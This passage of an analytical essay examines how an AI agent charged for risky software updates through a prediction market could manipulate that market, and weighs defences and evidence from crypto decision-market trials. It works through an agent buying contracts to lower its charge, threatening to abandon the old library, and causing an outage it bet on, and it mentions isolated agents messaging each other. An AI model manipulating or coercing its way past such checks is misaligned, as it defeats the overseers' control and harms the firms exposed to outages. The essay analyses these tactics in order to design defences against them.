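The agent that wrote the update has the most at stake in the library market, because the closing price determines what it pays. It can lower the price by betting against an outage, or bet on an outcome and then cause it. It can also make the old version of the library more dangerous, so that the update looks harmless by comparison.

### A $335 loss that saves $60,000

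Suppose honest traders have worked out that the update has a 10% chance of causing an outage, and have moved the price to $0.10. The charge is $100,000, so an agent that values the update at $50,000 should drop it. Instead, the agent buys contracts that pay $1 if the update goes out and no outage follows, which lowers the price of an outage. To bring that price down to $0.04, it needs

contracts bought = 10,000 × ln[(0.96/0.04) / (0.90/0.10)] ≈ 9,808

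cost = 10,000 × ln(0.10/0.04) ≈ $9,163

If there is no outage, the contracts pay $9,808 and the agent makes $645. If there is one, it loses $9,163. On average the result is

0.90 × 645 − 0.10 × 9,163 ≈ −$335

The charge falls from $100,000 to $40,000. The agent pays it, pushes the update and nets about $9,665 on average, while the other firms face $100,000 of expected harm.

This is cheap because each cent off the price saves the agent $10,000, whereas the cost of moving the price depends only on b. The agent would therefore go much further than four cents. Its gain at a closing price of r is

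50,000 − 1,000,000r − b × [0.10 ln(0.10/r) + 0.90 ln(0.90/(1 − r))]

With b = $10,000, this is highest at a price of about a tenth of a cent, where the charge is only $991.

If nobody trades against the agent, the sponsor can deter it only by making b large enough that the gain is negative at every price. The hardest price to rule out is about 2.8 cents, where the charge leaves the agent $22,000 and the bracket equals 0.058, so b must be about 22,000/0.058, or $379,000. The sponsor's worst-case loss is then 379,000 × ln(1/0.03), or about $1.33 million, which is more than the outage would cost. Even the limit on the sponsor's expected payment rises to about $51,000, roughly what the update is worth to the agent.

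### When the agent ignores everything after Friday

These figures apply to an agent that counts the money it will get back when the contracts settle. An agent that gives no weight to anything after Friday counts the whole $9,163 as lost. At four cents it pays $49,163 in total for an update worth $50,000, so it gains only $837. Manipulation is therefore more expensive for an agent with the short horizon that made the charge necessary.

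| With b = $10,000 unless stated | Agent counts later payouts | Agent ignores later payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | 0.1 cents | 1 cent |
| Cash spent on contracts | $46,141 | $23,026 |
| Trading cost as the agent sees it | $3,675 | $23,026 |
| Charge | $991 | $10,000 |
| Gain from pushing the update | $45,334 | $16,974 |
| b needed to deter the agent | $379,000 | $18,700 |
| Sponsor's worst-case loss at that b | $1.33 million | $65,500 |

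A b of $18,700 is affordable, but it works only if the agent bears the cash cost by Friday. If trading continues after the sponsor has fixed the charge, the agent can sell its contracts back to the market maker. If nobody else has traded in between, the sale returns the price to ten cents and the agent recovers the full $9,163 it spent on the manipulation. A private buyer who knew the true risk would pay about $8,827 for the contracts, leaving the agent with a $335 loss, the same loss that a patient trader would expect.

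Credit has a similar effect. If a broker lets the agent put down a tenth of the price, the agent counts a cost of $916. An ally with a longer horizon, most obviously the company that owns the agent, can also do the trading. The company gains from the update and will still be there to collect on the contracts. If it pays for them from an account that the agent's objective leaves out, the agent counts no cost.

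### Whether other traders would push back

The usual reply is that manipulators attract traders who bet against them. Hanson's post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to noise traders, people whose trades carry no information about an asset's value. Informed traders make money from noise traders, so a market with more noise trading attracts more information and usually has more accurate prices.

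*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who prefers prices closer to a target. Other traders don't know the target, but they adjust their trades for the target they expect, so the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits of informed traders.

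In his slides on conditional markets, Hanson says that a wish to bias the price does no damage if traders know its total strength, or if the people who have it know nothing special about the asset. The priced agent meets neither condition. Everyone knows that it wants a lower price, but only the agent knows what the update is worth to it, and therefore how much it will spend. It also knows more about its own code than anyone else. Hanson's model implies that this mix of private knowledge and private motive reduces accuracy, although it also attracts speculators.

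The other difficulty is how the speculators get paid. In a market that settles every bet, a speculator could move the price from four cents back to ten and expect to gain the $335 that the agent expects to lose. In the library market, that correction would stop the update and void her bet. She does better to stop at 4.9 cents, where the agent still goes ahead and she expects to make about $118. The agent now pays $49,000 instead of $40,000, which takes most of its profit and leaves it about $665 after its expected trading loss.

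The agent also risks nothing by trying. If opponents push the price too high, it drops the update and gets its $9,163 back.

The manipulation can help the people who gave the original warning. Once the agent pushes the price down and acts, the developer who had raised it from three cents to ten holds a bet that counts, and she expects $530 instead of nothing. Traders who foresee this have a reason to warn early. The sponsor still can't use the warning, because if the sponsor charged the earlier, higher price, the update would stop and the warning would again earn nothing.

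The proxy method of Wang and Pfeiffer works better here because traders bet on the sponsor's private test instead of on the outage. In the earlier example, a 10% outage risk corresponds to a 12.5% chance of failing the test, and the agent would have to push the price of failure down to eight cents to get a charge of $40,000. A speculator who corrected that price would expect to make about $119, even if the update never went out. However, the agent wrote the code, so it might also lower its charge by writing the code to pass the test.

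### Experiments with manipulators

Laboratory studies give the standard reply some support. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) cites an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, because the other traders compensated by changing the prices they would accept. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues), outsiders forecast an asset's value from its market price alone, and the prices helped them considerably. When the experimenters gave some traders a stake in those forecasts, those traders tried to move prices, but the outsiders' forecasts became no less accurate.

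Teschner and colleagues also cite a result that is worse for the sponsor. In an experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter, manipulators with plenty of money and a single aim misled observers. An agent with $50,000 at stake could fairly be described the same way. Traders' unaccepted offers remained informative, so observers could have learned something from them, but a market run by an automated market maker has no such offers.

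Outside the laboratory, Rasooly and Rozzi found that manipulated prices could persist for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume. A market on one library update would be small and would close within a week. An updated version of *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites Rasooly and Rozzi's study.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers who could base decisions on market prices used those prices too little when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone also led the managers to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market. A sponsor that applies a fixed formula avoids this mistake, but it also has to accept a price that any sensible manager would distrust.

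Teschner and colleagues tested conditional markets directly. The goal was for a computer to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Participants recruited online knew the exact contents and traded on each urn with a logarithmic market maker for eight rounds. The experimenters excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules. In rounds where participants could earn more by misleading the computer, doing so earned them on average five times as much as honesty.

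In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone. When the computer drew from both urns, so that there was no decision to influence, the pricing errors in the two markets added up to about 33 points in the rounds where lying could have been profitable. When the computer used the prices to choose an urn, the errors were about six points larger. Across all rounds, the worse urn then ended up with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both. People manipulated the prices, but much less than the rewards would suggest.

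A decision rule that gave both urns some chance of being picked did not reduce manipulation, and it led the computer to pick the worse urn 40.2% of the time. These results count against random choice in general, but the article does not describe the scaled payoffs that the proof by Chen and colleagues requires.

The second experiment put 186 people into pairs. In the rounds where lying could pay, errors were 0.6 points lower when the computer followed the prices than when it chose at random. The standard error was five points, so the result is compatible with errors anywhere from ten points lower to nine points higher. An effect as large as the one in the first experiment is well within that range, so Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation is too strong.

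These traders also had no interest in which urn the computer chose, beyond their trading profits. Teschner and colleagues cite a separate study by Gimpel and Teschner that found manipulation in conditional markets where traders did have an outside interest. They also report that, although they knew exactly how to manipulate the market, they felt tempted to trade honestly in trial runs because people have a strong habit of pushing a price towards their own belief. A software agent trained to maximise its reward may not have that habit.

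### Proposals to organisations run by markets

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum, examines proposers who stand to gain if their proposal is approved. It considers an online organisation whose members hold a tradable token. The organisation accepts a proposal if conditional markets price the token at least 2% higher with the proposal than without it.

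In one of its examples, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting that nobody needs. The token would be worth $0.98 if the organisation accepted and $1.00 if it refused. The proposer keeps buying the "accept" token at $1.02, four cents more than it would be worth. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the proposer loses $400,000 and gains $1 million. The traders would have to sell 25 million to cancel the gain. Many holders won't sell, even if they dislike the proposal, because selling means giving up their stake in the organisation. This part of the problem is milder in the library market, where anyone can buy outage contracts from the market maker. *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* raises the underlying objection that a speculator with a private benefit will pay more for conditional shares than a disinterested one.

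A proposer can also deter opponents by leaving out details. In another example from the post, a $750,000 deal is worth only $150,000, but its terms are confidential. A sceptic who bets against it would make $26,000 if the deal is as bad as it looks and lose $60,000 if the hidden terms are good. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of good terms, she expects to lose $8,400, so she stays out even though she thinks the deal is probably bad. The library's sponsor demands the exact code, which leaves less to hide, but an agent could still be vague about how quickly it will release the update or who will watch for faults.

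The proposer can also gain by choosing when to file. The post describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if it secures a slot with a major exchange and $100,000 if it does not. The chance of securing the slot is 20%, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. If the proposer files before anyone knows about the slot, the price mostly reflects the cases in which the slot is secured and the organisation accepts. An agent that knew when an audit was due could similarly exploit an averaged price by timing its filing so that news from the audit came near the end of the averaging window.

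In all these schemes, a proposer whose proposal fails loses only the cost of submitting it. According to the post, this kind of futarchy needs reviewers who can reject abusive proposals, but those reviewers could approve their own. The library's sponsor already has that kind of power, because it controls the registry, writes the contract and appoints the judge.

### Making the default worse

The charge depends on the difference between two risks, so the agent can reduce it by making the old version of the library more dangerous. The gatekeeper post calls this tactic fail-branch sabotage. For example, a firm that supplies an organisation with liquidity asks for a $500,000 renewal that is worth $100,000, and threatens to leave if refused. The threat lowers the token's value after a refusal from $1.00 to $0.965. The organisation now accepts if the token's price given acceptance is at least about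 $0.984. The token would be worth $0.99 after acceptance, so the organisation agrees to overpay by $400,000.

Suppose the library's update carries a 10% risk and the old version 1%, so the charge is $90,000. The agent also maintains the old version, and announces that it will stop if its update does not go out. Traders believe it and raise the default price to six cents. Both prices are correct, and the charge falls to $40,000 without the agent making any trades. The agent then pushes the update.

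The agent loses little by doing this, because it never has to carry out a threat that works. It could also make another threat next month. The post adds that a market where threats succeed rewards people for finding new ways to do damage.

A commenter argues that traders would penalize such proposals by more than their direct cost. He or she recalls a request that Kleros, a crypto arbitration project, hire someone at an inflated salary. The hire might have cost 1% or 2% of the project's value, but the commenter would have marked the token down by 5% to 10% if it had gone through, because it would have shown that the project gives in to politics. The post's author answers that a large enough threat would still succeed. The commenter's argument is even weaker in a harm market, because an outage contract pays only for the outage it covers, so its price can't include the damage from setting a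 precedent.

The sponsor could set the default in advance, for instance at last month's risk of 1%, so that the agent's threat would not affect the charge. But a fixed default can't respond to real changes in risk either. In the earlier security example, the sponsor should credit the agent with $20,000 during an attack. With the default fixed at 1% and the update's risk at 8%, the sponsor would instead charge the agent $70,000, and the library would go without its fix during the attack.

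A more precise remedy is to charge the agent separately for any step that worsens the default. Abandoning the old version raises its risk by five percentage points, so the agent would owe $50,000 for that. This works for an agent that has agreed to maintain the library, but it is harder to justify for a volunteer, who may be free to stop at any time.

### Betting on an outage and then causing it

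*What are prediction markets?* describes the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA funded to forecast political events. In 2003 the press called it a market in terrorism futures, because people might profit from attacks they helped bring about, and the programme was cancelled within a day. Hanson has said the market would not have taken bets on where or when an attack would happen. The worry still applies in general to contracts that pay out on harm, because they give their holders a reason to want it.

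The charged agent has little reason to bet on an outage before the sponsor sets the charge. Raising the price from three cents to just under five would add almost $20,000 to its bill, and it could make at most $5,108 on the bet by causing the outage. If trading continued after the charge was set, the agent could buy at prices up to 99 cents without affecting the charge, cause the outage and make about $35,000. Trading therefore has to end when the sponsor sets the charge, both to prevent this and to prevent resale.

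Other people are a bigger worry, especially in markets on rare disasters. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* argues that someone who can influence several outcomes equally easily gains most by causing the least likely one. A contract priced at 1% returns a hundred times the stake if the outcome occurs. A reply to the paper disputes that outcomes are ever equally easy to cause, but breaking software is often easier than keeping it working. In the earlier example of a $1 billion disaster, the sponsor needed b = $3.56 million to pay a developer $5,000 for her research. At that b, the same trade costs about $3,200 and pays $8.2 million if the disaster happens, so the subsidy meant to attract researchers would also reward a saboteur.

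Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for payment rules that never reward anyone for making things worse. They identify every proper scoring rule with this property and show that, with n forecasters, the sponsor may have to pay roughly n times as much in the worst case as under rules without it. If a software library has a hundred contributors, any of them could break it, so each would need something to lose by doing so.

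The same conflict arises when a company asks its programmers when they will finish. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes a worker whose score, 2 × forecast − actual time, rises with a longer forecast and falls with a later finish. The manager is rewarded for an accurate forecast. If the job needs ten days and the worker and manager honestly forecast ten, the worker scores 10. If they forecast 15 and the worker slows down to match, the worker scores 15 and the manager still has a perfect forecast. Bacon and colleagues remove this incentive by making the score fall with every extra day the job takes, whatever the forecast, while still rewarding an honest forecast.

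The same approach works for outages. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a chance r scores 1 − (1 − r)² if there is an outage and 1 − r² if there is not. An outage therefore raises the score by 2r − 1, which is at most one point, when r = 1. If the sponsor subtracts one point whenever there is an outage, no forecaster can gain by causing one. An honest forecast still gives the highest expected score, because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast.

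### When a bet works as a bond

A trader who would lose money in an outage has a reason to prevent one. This applies to the agent that pushed the price down to four cents, because its 9,808 contracts pay nothing if the library fails. The contracts therefore act as a small bond.

The bond is usually too small to change the agent's behavior. Suppose $5,000 of extra testing would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. The testing would save other firms $60,000 on average but raise the value of the agent's contracts by only $588. The agent would need more than 83,000 contracts for the testing to pay for itself. Even then, an agent that ignores everything after Friday would not test.

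A proposer can wait to see how heavily others bet against it before deciding whether to do the work. In the gatekeeper post, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. If it delivers nothing, it loses three cents on each token it bought to support the price. If other traders sell it 4 million tokens, it would lose $120,000, which is less than the cost of delivery, so it takes the payment and does no work. If they sell it 10 million, it would lose $300,000, so it delivers the partnership and the tokens become worth what it paid. The company behind the library update could likewise promise the extra testing and carry it out only if its opponents had bet heavily enough. To prevent this, the sponsor could require proof of the testing before the update goes out.

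### Banning or limiting the agent's trades

The obvious defence, banning the agent from trading, removes the best-informed trader. Suppose the market puts the risk at 6% while the agent's private tests show 1%. Without the agent's information, the charge of $60,000 blocks an update with a net value of $40,000. The agent would correct that error if it could trade, but it would never reveal that an update the market trusts is dangerous. A ban therefore mostly suppresses good news, whether true or false. Publishing the test results would let the true good news still reach the market.

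A ban is also hard to enforce, because the agent's owner, its staff, their friends and other copies of the agent can all open accounts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages during a test, so agents with separate accounts may still coordinate their trades.

Hanson prefers identifying a biased group's trades to forbidding them. If the sponsor labelled the agent's account, other traders could see how much of a price fall came from the agent and discount it. The label would also let insiders correct selection bias, as described earlier. Teschner and colleagues cite Rothschild and Sethi's argument that manipulation is fairly easy to recognise from trading records. But recognising it is not enough if nobody earns anything by reversing it, so the sponsor would need a rule for setting aside suspect trades.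 Even then, the agent could trade through someone else.

Locking positions would stop the agent from selling its contracts before they settle. Combined with a ban on credit, this makes a short-sighted agent face the full cash cost, which is why a b of about $18,700 can deter it. The agent could get around the lock by privately promising someone the later payout in return for cash today. The lock also would not deter a patient owner.

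Limits on trade size affect upward and downward price moves differently. Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies a manipulator who wants to raise a forecast as far as possible and doesn't care about losing money. The manipulator's best strategy is to imitate a trader with very strong evidence, and the paper's remedy is to cap how far the price can move. In the library market, a cap of one cent per trader would keep the developer's warning from raising the price above four cents.

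A cap on how much cash each trader can spend interferes less with warnings. Under a $1,000 cap, the developer can still raise the price from three cents to ten, because outage contracts are cheap and the whole trade costs $749. The agent can push the price down only from ten cents to about nine. But the cap would also bias charges upwards by stopping an honest trader from correcting a false alarm, since moving the price from six cents to two takes about $11,000. An agent with ten accounts can also evade the cap.

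A random closing time makes last-minute trades riskier. Teschner and colleagues describe the American Civics Exchange, which awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed moment. Traders began moving prices just before the deadline, so the exchange switched to an unannounced time on the final day. In a conditional market, an uncertain closing time can distort prices, as Dynomight's daily draws showed. The sponsor should therefore keep the random window short and avoid times when news is likely.

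The sponsor could also try to remove the agent's reason to lie. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision their forecasts influence. For the library, a simple way to cancel the stake would be to pay the agent $50,000 whenever the update doesn't go out, and to reward accurate forecasts on top. The agent would then lose nothing by being honest, because it would earn the same from either decision. But it could also invent dangerous updates and collect $50,000 for each one the sponsor turned down.

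### Compulsory bonds

A compulsory bond deals with the owner's patience directly. After trading ends, the sponsor makes the company buy N contracts at the closing price, each paying $1 if there is no outage, and hold them to settlement. If the true risk is p and the closing price is r, the company pays 1 − r for contracts that are worth 1 − p. Its expected cost, including the charge, is

L × r + N × (p − r)

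At an accurate price, the bond costs the company nothing on average. If the company or its agent has pushed the price from ten cents to four, the charge falls by $60,000, but the company overpays by six cents for every contract. With N = 500,000, it loses $30,000 on the bond, half of what it saved. With N = 1 million, it loses the full $60,000. Its total expected cost is then $100,000 whatever the price, so the company gains nothing by manipulating it.

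The full bond also gives the company a $60,000 incentive to pay for the $5,000 of testing. However, the charge and the bond together require $1 million in advance, which makes them equivalent to the refundable deposit described earlier. A short-sighted agent would refuse to post it, so the company would have to provide the money and keep the agent's objective tied to the charge alone. If the company paid an insurer to post the bond, the insurer would have to estimate the risk itself, and its premium would give the sponsor a second estimate, which the agent could not move by trading.

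## What trials of decision markets have shown

Most of the organisations that have let conditional prices determine real decisions are cryptocurrency groups. They have used conditional markets to award grants and manage their own funds, not to price harm, but their trials still show how accurate the prices can be, how much trading the markets attract and who trades. Nearly all the evidence comes from the organisers or from firms that do business in cryptocurrency.

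### Three field trials

In March 2025, Optimism, which develops a family of connected blockchains called the Superchain, ran a grant contest among 22 projects. Forecasters predicted how much each project's deposits on the Superchain would grow over 84 days if it received 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The five projects with the highest forecasts got the grants. Optimism's usual committee, the Grants Council, picked its own five from the same list. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades after 4,122 suspected bots were removed. The forecasters traded with play money, but Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* lists prizes totalling 10,000 OP for the top 30.

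The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the Uniswap crypto exchange, ran a smaller contest with real money that July. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days. They bet on how much four lending services would hold in deposits on Unichain, Uniswap's blockchain, with and without a $100,000 grant. The grant went to Morpho, the service with the largest gap between its two forecasts. The company Butter built the markets for both contests.

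MetaDAO has run decision markets for itself and other decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) since November 2023. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading on each proposal lasts three days, and the proposal passes if the token's average price in the "pass" market is at least 3% above its average price in the "fail" market. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by early 2025. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, from October 2026, says that decision markets now govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, which is the amount of money under their control rather than the amount traded.

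| | Optimism | Uniswap | MetaDAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Five grants among 22 projects | One grant among four services | 62 by early 2025 |
| Traders | 430 | 29 | 1,648 across one DAO's four decisions, few in most others |
| Money traded | Play money | Over $70,000 | $2.26 million from May 2024 to early 2025 |
| Outcome measure | Growth in deposits over 84 days | Average deposits over 30 days | Token price |
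| Result | Forecasts for the winners about $208 million too high in total | Winner 11.8% above expectation | No later outcome to check prices against |

### Right order, wrong size

Optimism's forecasters expected the five winning projects to gain about $239 million in deposits. A commenter on Optimism's forum put the actual gain at about $31 million, about an eighth of the forecast.

The market's ranking did better. The forecasters' five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the council's five. But the two lists shared two projects, and most of the difference came from one of the forecasters' other picks, Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The forecasters' favourite, Rocket Pool, still had no deposits at the end by the contest's definition. This is weak evidence that the market ranked projects better than the council.

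The commenter, speaking as a council member, also called the council a poor comparison group because it had little more than a list of names to judge from. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal application process.

Optimism suggests that the forecasts were inflated partly because forecasters risked only play money by exaggerating, and because a high forecast could win a grant for a project they favoured. Forecasters may also have anchored on the markets' starting level of 50 million play tokens, which would fit with the top ten forecasts all falling between $37 million and $59 million.

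A grant contest can still work despite such errors because it only has to rank proposals correctly, but a harm charge depends on the size of the probability. If traders overstated the library update's 3% risk eightfold, the charge would be $240,000 instead of $30,000, and the agent would drop an update worth making.

The Uniswap result looks much better. Morpho's deposits averaged $207 million, which implies a forecast of about $185 million. However, this is only one forecast, and it was for total deposits, not the part that the grant added. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) lists a separate $250,000 commitment to Morpho for lending incentives on the same blockchain, so the grant was not the only thing attracting deposits. It also gives Morpho's deposits in September as $141 million, about a third below the average used to settle the market.

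Uniswap's published accounts give different winning rules. Before the contest, Geer (2025) wrote in *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* that the grant would go to the service with the highest forecast deposits. According to the later report, it went to the service with the largest difference between the funded and unfunded forecasts. The first rule could reward an already popular service that had no use for the money. A sponsor would make the same mistake if it charged an agent for the total risk of an outage instead of the risk added by the agent's action.

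MetaDAO's prices are harder to check. If a proposal passes, trades in its "pass" market become ordinary token trades, and no later measurement settles them. Nobody can see how the token's price would have moved if the proposal had failed.

### What happened to the losing options

Futarchies shut down the market on any policy they reject, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes, so MetaDAO's rejected proposals go untested. In the Uniswap contest, nobody learned what the other three services would have done with $100,000, or how Morpho would have done without it.

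Optimism's contest accidentally tested some options the forecasters had rejected, because the council gave equal grants to five projects outside the forecasters' top five. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* then estimated the effect of the forecasters' grants by comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. Funded projects seemed to grow faster, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth.

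This comparison treats the 17 projects below the cutoff as unfunded, but Optimism's list of grants shows that the council funded the sixth, seventh and eighth. Depending on when those grants arrived, the analysis may have compared funded projects with other funded projects.

Unlike Replication Markets, none of the three trials gave every option a chance of selection. Butter knew about the problem. Its presentation *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) lists controlled trials and decision selection bias among its open research questions, and describes payments that require full support (a chance of selection for every option) as costly.

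### How much people traded

The Uniswap contest needed eight markets, two for each service, so the average market attracted about $9,000. On MetaDAO, the average decision after May 2024 drew 246 trades of about $219 each, or roughly $54,000 across its two markets. Each of these decisions affected a whole organisation or a $100,000 grant, so an agent's routine actions would attract far less interest from traders. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* concludes that the method seems useful only for decisions big enough to move the token's price.

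MetaDAO has since found another source of liquidity. Its system lends part of the money in a token's ordinary trading pool to that token's decision markets, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. A contract on a library outage has no such pool, so its sponsor would have to provide the money.

A trial at Filecoin, a data-storage network, suggests that bad outcomes may also attract less interest. It ran one prediction market on which projects would be in the top 10% for funding and another on which would be in the bottom 10%. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports notably more trading in the top-10% market. Traders were forecasting a funding decision rather than harm, so this is only weak evidence about harm markets. But traders in a harm market would have to study what might go wrong, and the sponsor shouldn't assume that interest alone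 will attract them.

### Traders with something to gain

All three trials were open to people who cared about the decision. Optimism suspects that some forecasters traded strategically to influence the grants, and Geer calls for stronger guardrails against insider bias at Uniswap. Neither reports how much of the trading came from insiders.

MetaDAO's best-known case involves Ben Hawkins, who proposed to buy $50,000 of its token below the market price. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a co-founder known as Proph3t says Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to make his proposal pass, much of it buying in the "pass" market. Others traded against him, and the proposal failed.

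Proph3t's side treats this as proof that the system resists manipulation, but it is one case, and Hawkins may have lost little because the system reverses purchases in the "pass" market when a proposal fails. Many of his opponents also owned the token, so they gained from defeating a bad proposal even if their bets were void. Traders in a harm market would lack this motive. For example, a developer who stops a dangerous library update owns nothing that becomes more valuable as a result.

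MetaDAO also has a human check on its proposals, since any three of six key holders can cancel them, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*. Robin Hanson has a stake in the platform's success. Blockworks reports that MetaDAO used its markets to approve paying him 0.1% of the token supply over two years as an adviser.

### How far the results carry over

None of these trials priced a rare event, which is their biggest gap. Deposits and token prices change every day, and a forecast of them can be roughly right. An outage either happens or doesn't, so a sponsor needs many cases to tell a 3% risk from a 6% risk. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a market can set an accurate charge for an unlikely harm.

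The trials also focused on benefits to an organisation, which limits what they show about harm, especially in MetaDAO's case. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets’ Next Frontier* argues that a token's price can guide a decision only if the results reach the people who hold the token. Harm to outsiders, by definition, does not reach them. MetaDAO's success in attracting traders is therefore weak evidence about a market on other people's losses. Uniswap's contest is a better guide because it paid forecasters according to a measured result, as a harm market would.

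Measuring success by deposits makes both the favorable and the unfavorable findings less reliable. Deposits move with cryptocurrency prices and exchange rates, and the forum commenter, writing some time after Optimism's contest closed, noted that the dollar had fallen by about 10% against the euro since the contest opened. Some of the forecasters' error may come from the measure, which would be less of a problem for a well-defined outage. But an error of nearly eight times is too large to dismiss, and trading with real money would have to remove most of it before a sponsor could use such prices.

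The trials' short duration is a minor problem for the library example, because Optimism's 84 days are close to the contract's 90. However, Optimism's forecasters had no real money tied up while they waited. The trials offer no evidence that traders would wait years for a harm to appear.

### A small trial of harm charges

The smallest informative trial would use harms that are frequent, minor and quick to appear. A large software company could run it on changes that AI agents make to its internal services, with the consent of the teams that outages would affect.

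Suppose each change is worth $200 to the agent and an outage costs other teams $5,000. A contract pays out if a change causes an outage within 24 hours, and the judge attributes an outage to the change if undoing the change ends it. Nine in ten changes carry a 1% risk of an outage and the rest carry 11%, for an average of 2%, but the two kinds look alike at first glance.

The company compares three ways to set the charge:

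- a fixed fee of $100, which is the average expected harm
- the estimate of a single forecasting model, multiplied by $5,000
- the closing market price, multiplied by $5,000

Each market opens at the model's estimate, so traders earn money only by improving on it. After trading closes, the company waives the charge for a random fifth of changes, all of which are released. It settles trades only on these changes, at five times the normal payment, which preserves traders' incentive to warn honestly. For every other change, it picks one of the three methods at random to set the charge.

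The waived changes provide a fair test because no charge has filtered out the dangerous ones. The company can score all three forecasts on the same outcomes with the logarithmic rule. It can also compare the market with the model using its own accounts. Its total payment to traders, divided by 5b, equals the amount by which the market's total score exceeds the model's, so the market did worse than the model if traders lost money overall.

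The number of waived changes needed is about

n = 7.85 × σ² / d²

where d is the average difference between two methods' scores and σ² is the variance of that difference. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If the model detects half of the risky changes and traders detect all of them, d is about 0.0073 and σ² is about 0.0235, so n is about 3,500. Only a fifth of charges are waived, so the company needs 17,500 proposals, which takes about three months at 200 a day.

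| Comparison | Waived changes needed | Total proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Market that spots all risky changes against the fixed fee | 1,700 | 8,500 |
| Market that spots all against a model that spots half | 3,500 | 17,500 |
| Market that spots three-quarters against a model that spots half | 7,700 | 38,500 |

A better forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions. The company can check this using the changes that carried a charge. Under the fixed fee, agents push every change, including risky ones that cause $550 of expected harm for a $200 benefit. An accurate market would stop those risky changes and save an average of $35 per proposal. Detecting that saving requires about 4,600 proposals under each method, and a trial of 17,500 proposals would provide slightly more than that. The market would save only $17.50 more per proposal than the model, and detecting that difference would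 require about 15,000 proposals under each method.

The waivers would let through about 350 risky changes, causing about 39 outages and a net loss of roughly $122,500. The market itself would cost little, since traders would earn only about $12,800 in total with b at $100. A trader who found a risky change that the model had missed would expect to earn about $13. That might cover the cost of having a program read the code, but not a person, so the trial would mostly test AI traders.

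The company could also let the agents trade in a random half of the markets. If prices closed lower in that half but outages were just as common as in the other, the agents would probably be trading to lower their own charges.

The required sample is inversely proportional to the harm rate. For a harm that follows one change in 10,000, the same comparison between market and model would need about 700,000 waived changes, which is far too many if each harm were a disaster.
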